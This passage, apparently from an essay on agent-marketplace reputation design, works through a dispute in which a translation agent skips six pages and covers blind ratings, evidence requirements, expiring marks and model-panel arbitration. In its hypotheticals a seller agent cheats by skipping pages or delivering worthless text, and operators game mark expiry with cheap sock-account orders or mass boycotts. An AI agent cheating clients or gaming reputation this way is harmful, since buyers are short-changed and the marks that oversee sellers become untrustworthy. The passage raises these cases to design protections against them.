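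An automatic check can find the six English pages but can't determine whether they belong there. For harder checks, a contributor to the *ERC-8004* forum discussion suggests letting a group vote on the result, having a trusted third party run the job again, or releasing the money after a set time unless the buyer objects. A second run can cost as much as the first, so it would make sense mainly for expensive orders or random samples.

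**Blind submission.** Each agent has one hour to submit a sealed rating, and the site publishes both together. The publisher's agent complains about the missing pages, and the translation agent complains about unclear instructions. Neither had seen the other's rating, so the site has no reason to treat the second complaint as revenge for the first, though either agent may have expected a bad rating. A short deadline matters more for agents than for people. If the translation agent takes 100 orders a day, about four more clients order before the complaint appears. With Airbnb's 14-day deadline, 1,400 could. But some defects take longer than an hour to find, so the buyer should still be able to claim the stake later.

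*Anonymous Credentials for Trustless Agents (ACTA)* proposes a stronger protection, letting clients submit feedback without revealing their addresses. This would help if the translation agent had many clients that day, but if it had only one, it would know who had complained.

**Each complaint should include evidence.** The publisher's agent has to name the six pages and the instruction it relies on, and the translation agent has to quote the wording it found unclear. This makes groundless complaints harder to submit and shows each side what the other expected. In the experiments by Zhu and colleagues, agents cooperated much less when a bare number replaced the written message. The drawback is a loss of privacy, since the manual may be confidential. The site can show the evidence only to the arbiter and publish a short reason.

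**Graded and expiring marks.** Until someone settles the dispute, the translation agent gets a small mark labelled as disputed. With the good delivery logs assumed earlier, a mark that costs a seller slightly more than 3 deters it from skipping six pages, but deterring it from delivering worthless text would require a mark that costs about 21. If the mark expired after nine trades, an agent with 100 orders a day would lose it in about two hours, and its operator could speed this up by placing cheap orders from another account. The site should therefore count only trades of similar value with different, verified operators towards expiry, although marks would then take longer to expire for honest agents with few clients.

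**Refusals don't count as offences.** If a museum's agent sees the disputed mark and gives its order to someone else, the site records nothing against the agent, even if the mark later turns out to be wrong. This rule shouldn't depend on a language model's judgement, because GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro often disapproved of justified refusals in tests by Wei and colleagues. The site can enforce the rule by accepting ratings only for completed trades. A separate draft standard on Ethereum's website has a similar rule, under which an agent's refusal to rely on another affects only the refusing agent's own trust decisions. However, an operator with thousands of agents could boycott an honest rival without leaving any bad rating for the rival to contest.

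The publisher's agent asks for a refund of 5.25, the price of six pages. A human expert would cost more than that, so the site uses a panel of models from different families as the arbiter and keeps human review for larger sums. The panel decides that the order was ambiguous. The translation agent translates the six pages at its own expense, receives its 35 and gets its stake back. The site removes both marks because neither agent cheated.

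A contributor to the *ERC-8004* forum discussion describes an existing program that writes a dispute's outcome into the validation and reputation registries in one step. This spreads corrections and mistaken rulings equally quickly. Arbitration also becomes less useful for deterrence as delivery logs improve. If the panel removes 80% of false marks and 10% of deserved ones, as in the earlier example, the expected loss from cheating under a permanent mark falls from 84.6 to 76.8. That is still well above a gain of 30, so the site can use the panel to protect honest agents without making cheating worthwhile, but it should send the panel only the disputes that the logs can't settle.
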